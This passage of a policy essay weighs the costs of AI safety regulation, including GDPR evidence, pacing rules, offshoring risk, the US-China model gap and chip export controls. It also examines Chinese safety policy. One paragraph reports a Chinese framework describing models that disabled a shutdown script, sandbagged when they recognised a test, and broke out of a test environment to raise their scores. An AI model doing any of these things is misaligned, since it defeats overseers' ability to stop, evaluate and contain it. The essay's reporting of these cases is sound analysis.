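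Krishnan also suspects that the brilliant young researchers AI companies want to hire would avoid compliance work. Amodei reports that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice when candidates told them this. Amodei has a stake in saying so, and people who admire a company's voluntary standards may still dislike government forms. But testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is applied research, so it appeals to researchers more than most compliance work does.

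Krishnan is most convincing about vague rules. When nobody knows what a law requires, a cautious lawyer may advise a company to wait or to do more than legislators intended. But vagueness can also speed up a release. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI read an ambiguous sentence in its own framework as permission to release the model without the extra safeguards.

### What European law has cost

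The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the most thoroughly studied technology regulation of recent years. Economists have usually measured its effects by comparing European companies with similar American ones before and after that date.

Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), applied this method to venture capital. In the months after the law took effect, European start-ups made 17.6 percent fewer deals per week relative to American ones, and raised 39.6 percent less in the average deal. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Demirer and colleagues, in *Data,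 Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), used a cloud computing provider's records to show that two years after the law began, European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms.

These large effects support the claim that a law's burden is greater than what companies budget for compliance. But the GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including start-ups with no lawyer, while frontier safety laws bind a handful of very rich companies. Having fewer apps in a store also doesn't necessarily mean slower progress at the frontier. The cloud study is the most relevant to proposals for pacing, because the GDPR made data more expensive to use and some pacing rules would limit compute, another essential input. Disclosure laws don't limit compute or make data more expensive to use.

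Estimates for the AI Act are much weaker. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the same percentage, along with a cost of up to €400,000 for some systems, and argues that such costs tempt companies to look for ways around the law. For a frontier developer, €400,000 is a small sum; Anthropic now spends that much on compute and infrastructure about every six minutes. The 17 percent is also a poor guide to frontier training budgets, because it was a worst case for "high-risk" systems whose makers had none of the required practices in place, and it predates the act's duties for general-purpose models.

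European law has also delayed some products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. Meta's AI assistant arrived in the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch, partly because the same regulator objected to Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts. Both delays arose from data protection law, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The companies kept developing the products in California during the delays, so these cases are weak evidence of how regulation affects the pace of frontier research.

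### How many months each kind of rule costs

A delay in releasing a model may not delay the next one. If the government tests a finished model for 30 days, the company loses 30 days of sales, but its researchers can keep working and can use the new model themselves. Development slows only if the company needs the revenue, the staff or the test results before it can continue. If a test leads an official to block further training, the delay could be much longer, depending on how long the company takes to fix the problem.

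Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would affect research directly, but it would also set a company back by less than its full length, because researchers could still use the previous model. If the new model would make research 30 percent faster, the wait sets the company back by 14 to 21 days. If it would double the speed of research, the loss is 30 to 45 days. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's own 14-day wait delays its research by three to seven days per model. Investors did not seem alarmed by the prospect of delay. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, which included a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The shares had fallen the week before, so the rise may have had other causes.

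The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes stricter speed limits in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). One proposal would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Another would require them to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

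Gan's economic model makes it possible to estimate what these rules would cost. It covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project thinks this would take 18 months at full speed. In the model,

speed of progress = research productivity of the current AI × √(compute spent on capability research).

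Because of the square root, four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so cutting capability research from its usual 50 percent of compute to 5 percent slows progress to about a third of its normal speed. Total compute doubles every six months, and by the end AI makes research ten times as productive as at the start, so the period lasts 33 months instead of 18. If the safety research also improves capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, as AI Futures Project assumes, the period lasts 28 months. Under the nine-month rule, it lasts at least 25 months.

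A one-year pause can delay the end of this period by much less than a year. If the pause comes at the very start and companies keep adding chips throughout, they resume with four times as much compute and finish only about five months late. They might recover more time by preparing training data during the pause, a loophole that AI Futures Project acknowledges. A regulator could prevent companies from catching up by limiting the share of compute that goes to research afterwards. Gan calculates that a developer starting a year late could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which would free the rest for safety work.

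| Rule | Main assumption | Delay to frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Costs rise by 1 to 2 percent | Less than a week |
| Disclosure with ten times as much friction | Costs rise by 10 to 20 percent | Four to seven weeks |
| Testing before release | 30 days per model, and the model passes | None to 30 days per model |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Each new model makes research 30 to 100 percent faster | Two to six weeks per model |
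| Only nine-month-old models in AI research | Gan's equations | Seven months or more in total |
| 70 percent of compute for customers, 25 percent for safety | Gan's equations | 10 to 15 months in total |
| One-year pause | Gan's equations | 5 to 12 months in total |

These calculations are rough, and the lower rows depend on guesses about a future AI takeoff, but the differences are so large that the inputs would have to be badly wrong to change the order of magnitude. For scale, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A disclosure law would cause a much shorter delay, even with Krishnan's friction, but the strictest speed limits could cause a longer one.

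The size of the delay also depends on the pace it is measured against. Ball, who signed the employees' letter on pacing, says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the signatories he knows want progress "still much faster than even today's rate". The public might not see that as a slowdown, but a company keeping to that pace would still lose ground to any rival that took full advantage of automated research.

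### Why a late month costs more

A month's delay sets a developer back further when AI is speeding up AI research. In Gan's model, developers at full speed cover about 1 percent of the distance from automated software engineering to expert-level AI in the first month, and about 25 percent in the last. A one-month lag that leaves a developer only slightly behind at the start could therefore mean a large gap in capability near the end.

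Late delays are also harder to recover from. In the same model, a one-year pause delays the finish by almost eleven months if it starts three months before the end, compared with five months if it starts at the beginning. Little work remains after a late pause, so developers have little time to benefit from the chips they added.

AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, because the danger is greater then and more capable AI can help with safety research. Slowing down when it helps safety most therefore also reduces the lead most. A fixed share of compute for research adds most of its extra time early, while the nine-month rule has more effect later. The nine-month rule would cause little delay if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so even people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid might accept it.

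The Institute for Progress would apply pacing only if automated research crossed a defined risk threshold, so companies would bear little burden before then. After that, the burden would be heaviest for companies that rely on automated research, which may include Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to investors to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. He also concludes that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

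Customers also lose value when developers slow down. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer puts all its compute into safety research before it resumes development. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two. The 75 percent is AI Futures Project's guess, and nobody knows how productive safety research would be. In the model, compute also keeps growing during those two years, although a company with no customers would struggle to pay for it. A pause that let companies keep serving customers would avoid that problem but leave less compute for safety research.

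### Do modest rules prevent harsher ones?

A light rule could have a large effect on speed if it changed which rules came later. Alexander thinks small regulations now could prevent bigger ones, because governments overreact after a catastrophe. He suggests that even a minor AI disaster might affect the industry the way the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation. Krishnan thinks rules mostly work like a ratchet, because sensible ones create a regulatory apparatus that then expands. His examples also include aviation after 2001.

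Krishnan and Alexander are both partly right about aviation. Congress federalised airport screening within about ten weeks of the September 11 attacks, and American airports made most passengers take off their shoes from 2006 until 2025. But the strict rules followed a disaster rather than growing steadily out of the milder ones before it. Financial regulation after 2008, another of Krishnan's examples, also fits Alexander's account better than Krishnan's, and Congress loosened some of the rules for smaller banks in 2018.

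So far, governments have been able to loosen AI rules as well as tighten them. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the EU postponed parts of the AI Act. There has also been little sign of overreaction. The attack on Hugging Face led to a voluntary accord, a lawsuit and several bills, but Congress has passed no binding law in response. A disaster that killed people might well produce a different reaction.

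The government can also act harshly without a disaster or a new statute. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define. A modest disclosure law would not have prevented that order.

Alexander's argument also requires the modest rules to make a disaster at least slightly less likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would lead to rules delaying developers by a year. A law that reduced this chance to 9 percent would prevent an average of between three and four days of delay, about as much as a disclosure law causes. That benefit would disappear if the same law made a later rule that causes a six-month delay two percentage points more likely. Neither probability is known well enough to settle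 the argument. People who think AI is dangerous may also regard some of the harsher rules as overdue rather than an overreaction.

Early rules might still make later ones better targeted. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order companies to slow down today with little preparation, but that more preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. Officials who had already read safety frameworks and incident reports would have a better idea of what to restrict after a disaster and what they could safely leave alone.

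## Would frontier development shift to China or to other countries?

A strict American law could cause the United States to lose its lead in two ways. Developers could move their data centres and researchers abroad, or they could stay and let rivals whom the law does not bind catch up. An American company that wanted to escape a safety law would be much more likely to go to the Gulf, Singapore or Britain than to China, where the government censors chatbots and makes companies register them before offering them to the public. China would therefore gain mainly if its own developers caught up.

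### What ties developers to a place

The need for chips is the strongest reason for frontier AI companies to stay in the United States. According to Epoch AI, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. A company that moved would need a host country with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and in the Gulf it would need US export licences to buy them. Most of the investors and cloud companies that pay for frontier training are also American.

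Higher pay also keeps researchers in the United States. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. According to the same paper, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

Electricity supply, however, gives developers a reason to build abroad. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Gulf states can offer energy and capital. OpenAI and its partners are building a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. But the US government can still influence such projects through export licences for chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department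 allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, and it could make compliance with American safety rules a condition of the next licence.

Chinese developers have already moved training abroad to get around US export controls on chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, on American chips they could not legally import. US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way, because cloud providers do not publish the figure (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

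In these cases the computing moved while the companies and their staff stayed at home. American developers could do the same to escape a law that covered only training on American soil. If the law covered a company wherever it trained, the company itself would have to leave to escape it, which is much harder. Small companies do sometimes leave, as when Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A frontier developer might more easily leave California for Texas, but that would not change the United States' lead.

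### Rules that apply to whatever a company sells

A company that moves abroad must still follow a law that covers everything sold in a market if it wants to sell there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way European rules shape products worldwide. She argued that this happens when a market is large, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, the rules target something that cannot easily move away, and following a single global standard is cheaper than following several. Consumers are much less mobile than factories or capital, so companies find it hard to escape rules that protect consumers.

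The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market of about 450 million people, wherever the company is based. A developer that moved from California to Abu Dhabi would have the same duties under the act as before.

The rules can also change what the company does elsewhere if they affect work that is hard to split by region. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected some parts of the EU's rules to spread this way, particularly those for high-risk systems sold by large American companies. They wrote before the EU had settled its duties for general-purpose models, but the same reasoning applies to those models. A frontier developer normally trains one model for the whole world, because a second training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If European law leads it to test that model or protect the weights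 better, people outside Europe benefit too. Release dates are much easier to vary by region. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe but released them elsewhere, citing what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment.

A company can also threaten to leave the market. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. A small country would find such a threat harder to resist. Lancieri expects governments and companies to weigh the risk that companies will seek out countries with lax rules against the burden of many conflicting rules. Lancieri thinks this may push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules.

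The United States could use its own market in the same way, by requiring safety tests for any AI sold to Americans, including AI from Chinese companies. Open-weight models are the main gap in this approach, because an American business can download one without buying anything from its developer. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Regulators could still place duties on the cloud companies that host open-weight models, but not on everyone who runs one privately.

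### Evidence from carbon and pollution rules

Economists have studied for decades whether strict environmental rules push dirty industry abroad. Leakage is the share of a rule's benefit lost because the regulated activity grows where the rule does not apply. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies that simulated climate policies in one group of countries. Leakage averaged 14 percent, so for every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide those countries cut, emissions elsewhere rose by 14 tonnes. When the policy also charged importers for the carbon in their goods, the average fell to 6 percent. That charge resembles a rule like the AI Act, because both apply to products sold in the market regardless of where companies make them.

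Studies of observed carbon leakage have mixed results. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing, but permit prices were low in the years they studied, and exposed industries received many permits free. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8 percent more carbon embodied in goods from countries without such targets.

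Research on air pollution rules found that some production moved in response, though not always to the places with the weakest rules. Hanna (2010) found that the US Clean Air Act led the multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and foreign output by 9 percent, but they did not favour developing countries in particular. Inside the United States, Greenstone (2002) found that counties under the strictest air rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years relative to other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to other American counties, which is easier than moving abroad.

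A case from battery recycling is closer to what opponents of AI regulation fear. A stricter American limit on lead in the air took effect in 2009. It protected Americans, but Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that recycling of old car batteries then shifted to Mexico, where standards were weaker, and that more babies near the Mexican plants had low birth weights.

These studies suggest that a mass departure of AI companies is unlikely, but their percentages do not apply to AI. A steel company can lose 5 percent of its business to foreign competitors with little effect on the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. If one AI system determines whether a catastrophe happens, a small change in who builds it could matter greatly. AI services are also cheaper to export than steel.

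Much carbon leakage also happens without any factory moving. When regulated countries burn less fuel, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. Similarly, if a law made American developers buy fewer AI chips, Nvidia could sell more to everyone else. Export controls would keep most of those chips out of China, so a safety law is less risky in this respect if the controls are strong.

### What Europe has to lose

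Europe hosts very little frontier development. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, though it credits Google's Gemini models jointly to the United Kingdom because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Mistral is the best-known developer in the EU. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, below OpenAI's o3 (146.8 in April) and DeepSeek's R1 (139.3 in January).

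The AI Act cannot have caused this gap, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Older European rules may have contributed, as the studies of the GDPR suggest, but so did scarcer investment capital and more expensive electricity. A European rule that slowed Mistral by several months would barely change the chance of a catastrophe, since Mistral is unlikely to build the decisive system.

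Europe could still lose influence over the companies likely to build frontier AI. The Commission can demand information about a model and order changes only if the developer wants to sell the model in Europe. If burdensome rules kept developers away, Europeans would lose both the products and this influence. So far, developers have mostly delayed products rather than abandoned the market.

Europe also has influence outside AI law, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chhabra calls control over chip-making equipment "a decisive point of strategic leverage". China cannot legally buy these machines, and the Netherlands probably does more to preserve the American lead by maintaining that restriction than European safety rules do to reduce it.

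### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates given in months put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI measures the lag as the time since an American model first reached a similar score, and found an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, and o3 had passed that score seven and a half months earlier, in April. The two scores' margins of error overlap, so a difference of a month or two in such estimates means little.

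The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, uses a method from school examinations. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

If capability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI then finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models even if they did not all take the same tests. CAISI (2026) gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

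This method put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, at about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own test results suggest a lag of only about two months. But *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes a longer estimate from DeepSeek's technical paper, which put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. A developer can choose tests that suit its model, and may have trained it on public ones. CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some private, which makes its own estimate more reliable, although CAISI is an American government body and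 the result suited the government.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. It did much worse in hacking tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten tries.

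Other organisations report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford's AI Index reported in April that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7 percent (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the state-run China Daily put it at around 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

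CAISI's results show that a small difference in scores can hide a large gap in ability. On one mathematics test, where both models were close to full marks, GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent and DeepSeek's model scored 96. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 78 and 44 percent.

| Who measured | What they compared | When | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
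| Epoch AI | Combined score on many benchmarks | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, its own assessment | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index | Top American and Chinese models | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Leading models' performance | June 2026 | 6 percent |

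It is unclear whether the gap is growing. UK AISI's figure for hacking was six to ten months for most of 2025 and then fell (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The drop suggests that China was catching up. In November, though, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could be as long as nine months. All of these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models (eWeek, *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*).

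### Why the gap is not larger

Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. China cannot yet close this gap with its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's chips will provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028.

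Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts, about a sixth of the power of a one-gigawatt centre.

Chinese developers have therefore relied heavily on foreign hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90 percent were trained on Western chips. Some of the chips China uses now are contraband. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. China's dependence on foreign chips may be weakening. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained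 a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

A tenfold shortage of compute would probably put Chinese models further behind if their developers could not learn from American ones. They can learn in several ways:

- **Published and leaked ideas.** Researchers talk, change jobs and work out methods from what companies release. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But ideas flow in both directions, and American companies also study Chinese research.
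- **Distillation.** A developer has a stronger model answer huge numbers of questions, then trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI thinks this can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Anthropic's Claude, and four billion can be enough to transfer some reasoning skills.
- **Theft.** In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stealing a finished model's weights would be worse, because it could close the gap overnight.

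The amount of distillation is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depends on capabilities taken from American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the uneven results of Moonshot's model as consistent with the accusation. American companies block much hacking help in their public models, so a model distilled from them would have fewer examples of hacking to learn from. But Moonshot might also have spent less effort training its model to hack. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique and the American response as political.

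A rough calculation supports Epoch AI's view. Scott Alexander thinks a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, yet Chinese models with about a tenth of the compute are only about eight months behind. At that rate, an eight-month lag would correspond to a compute shortage of only 2.2- to 4.6-fold. If Alexander is right, Chinese developers perform as if they had two to five times as much compute as they do, and copying could account for most of that difference. Anthropic, which competes with the companies this would hurt, thinks that ending both distillation and evasion of chip export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

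### Chip sales matter more than disclosure laws

We can use the same arithmetic to compare safety laws with export controls. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander cites Institute for Progress forecasts of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If American companies could sell advanced chips freely to China, the ratio would fall to about 1.7, and with more aggressive exports China could add more than the United States.

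The table converts these ratios into time. The third column uses Alexander's estimate of how much time a tenfold advantage is worth. The last column uses an assumed value of seven to eight months, which is closer to the gap that testers have measured.

| Change | American compute advantage | Lead lost, Alexander's estimate | Lead lost, measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laws that add 2 percent to costs | 10 to 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days | About 2 days |
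| Smuggling at the usual rate | 31 to 10 times | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Free chip sales as well | 10 to 1.7 times | 9 to 18 months | 5 to 6 months |

Selling chips freely would shrink the lead about 90 times as much as the safety laws would, whichever conversion is right. This would take time, because the forecasts cover chips added in a single year and developers need months to install them and train new models.

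So far, 2026 looks closest to the forecast with smuggling. Trump allowed limited chip sales early in the year, but Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reported in the spring that Nvidia had been unable to ship its H20 or H200 chips to China. America's share of the compute delivered since 2022 is about seven times China's, slightly below the forecast, but that total includes chips China bought before the controls tightened and leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Policy could still change China's access to compute quickly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

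Critics of export controls say they encourage China to build its own chip industry. They are partly right, because Nvidia's absence has given Chinese chipmakers customers, and their chips are becoming competitive for running models, though not for training them. Alexander replies that even without the controls, China would develop its own chips and use American ones in the meantime. Beijing had already subsidised its chip industry for years before the controls. Critics also argue that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. Alexander finds no sign that their models use compute more efficiently than American ones, and he points out that nobody recommends strict safety laws as a way to make American companies more efficient.

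Some politicians and officials, including David Sacks according to Alexander, worry that safety laws would help China compete but favour selling it chips. On these figures, that combination makes little sense unless the aim is to sell chips rather than stay ahead. But the strictest speed limits that the AI Futures Project has proposed could delay American developers by seven to 15 months, reducing their lead at least as much as unrestricted chip sales would. A government that wanted such limits would have a much stronger reason to enforce its chip controls first.

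### Would followers slow down too?

If Chinese developers learn from American models, slower American progress should also slow them. The size of this effect depends on how they learn and how long the slowdown lasts.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that Chinese developers only copy American models, reproducing each one eight months after its release. If American developers then stop for six months, the copying continues, because the Chinese developers still have eight months' worth of American models to reproduce. By the end of the pause, the American lead has shrunk to two months' worth of progress. Two months later, the Chinese developers run out of models to copy and have to wait six months until they can reproduce the first one released after the pause. By then the lead is back to eight months. If Chinese developers did not depend on American ones at all, the lead would stay at two months.

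Followers' dependence on the leader therefore helps to restore its lead after a pause, but does little to protect that lead during the pause. This matters if the pause comes shortly before someone builds a decisive system. A pause longer than eight months would let developers that only copy the leader catch up but not overtake it, since they would have nobody left to copy.

Real developers fall between these extremes. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy. DeepSeek invented GRPO, a training method that other developers have adopted. So Chinese progress would continue during an American pause, though probably more slowly once Chinese developers had used up the most useful American ideas. Chinese leaders might also spend more on AI if they saw a chance to overtake the United States,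 although Chan told a House committee in April that AGI was not their goal.

A delay in release differs from a delay in training because the company can still use the new model internally, while Chinese developers cannot yet distil it. A 30-day wait for government tests could slightly lengthen the American lead if nobody steals the model and the company can afford to lose a month of sales.

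## Are the countries that would gain less careful about safety?

The case against strict American rules depends on the developers who gain from them being more dangerous than those who lose ground. People who assume this about China often cite evidence about a different question. It helps to ask separately whether a state regulates AI, whether its rules and developers deal with catastrophic risk, and whether its political aims would make powerful AI dangerous even if people kept it under control. China regulates AI heavily, but a government can police chatbots for years without asking whether one could help someone build a biological weapon. A Chinese company might also run excellent safety tests and then hand an obedient system to a state that uses it for repression.

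### What China tests before release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Companies must also register other systems, such as those that recommend videos and news. By 2024 the CAC's database held more than 3,000 algorithms, according to Longterm Wiki.

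The tests are mostly about content. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, such as inciting subversion of state power, ethnic discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. At least 90 percent of the answers they sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and answer at least 95 percent of a set of permitted ones. Many of the permitted questions are about Chinese politics and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject.

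China turned its early requirements into national standards in 2025. The final versions still focused on current harms instead of frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. A model could meet these standards and still write malware or deceive its developer. The registration rules cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it. California's SB 53 requires much less before release, but it covers internal use.

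### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese officials have started to write about catastrophic risk in some detail. Their fullest treatment is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. The government released it on 14 September at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

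In the Chinese text, the committee describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately did worse after recognising a test. Others broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores, which sounds much like the attack on Hugging Face. The committee writes that AI is beginning to speed up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether this outruns human control. It wants research into common principles for catastrophic AI risks. But it calls innovation and development the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls among the safety risks.

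The framework is guidance. When TC260 published the previous version, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it was not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The committee's AI safety working group is active. In May 2026, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

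Binding law has moved more slowly. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the article created no new obligations for developers. Since issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator has not hurried to write new binding law and has relied on yearly updates to the framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is also turning its principles into rules for AI agents that would leave decisions with the user. Officials recently announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). For now, China appears to have no binding rule that, like the EU's AI Act, requires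 developers to assess and reduce the risk of biological misuse or loss of control.

It is hard to tell how worried China's leaders are. In July 2026, Xi Jinping made his first known public remarks about loss of control of AI. Analysts in DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the term. An earlier report by a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one analyst said that officials had put AI safety up for discussion but "haven't made up their mind" about it.

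The Chinese government sent mixed signals in September. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted that the Cyberspace Administration of China drew attention to loss of control and to AI's use in biology. The foreign ministry, however, dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing is more immediately worried that people will use AI to tear society apart. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Officials who believe this have a reason to write standards but little reason to slow companies down.

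### How Chinese developers compare

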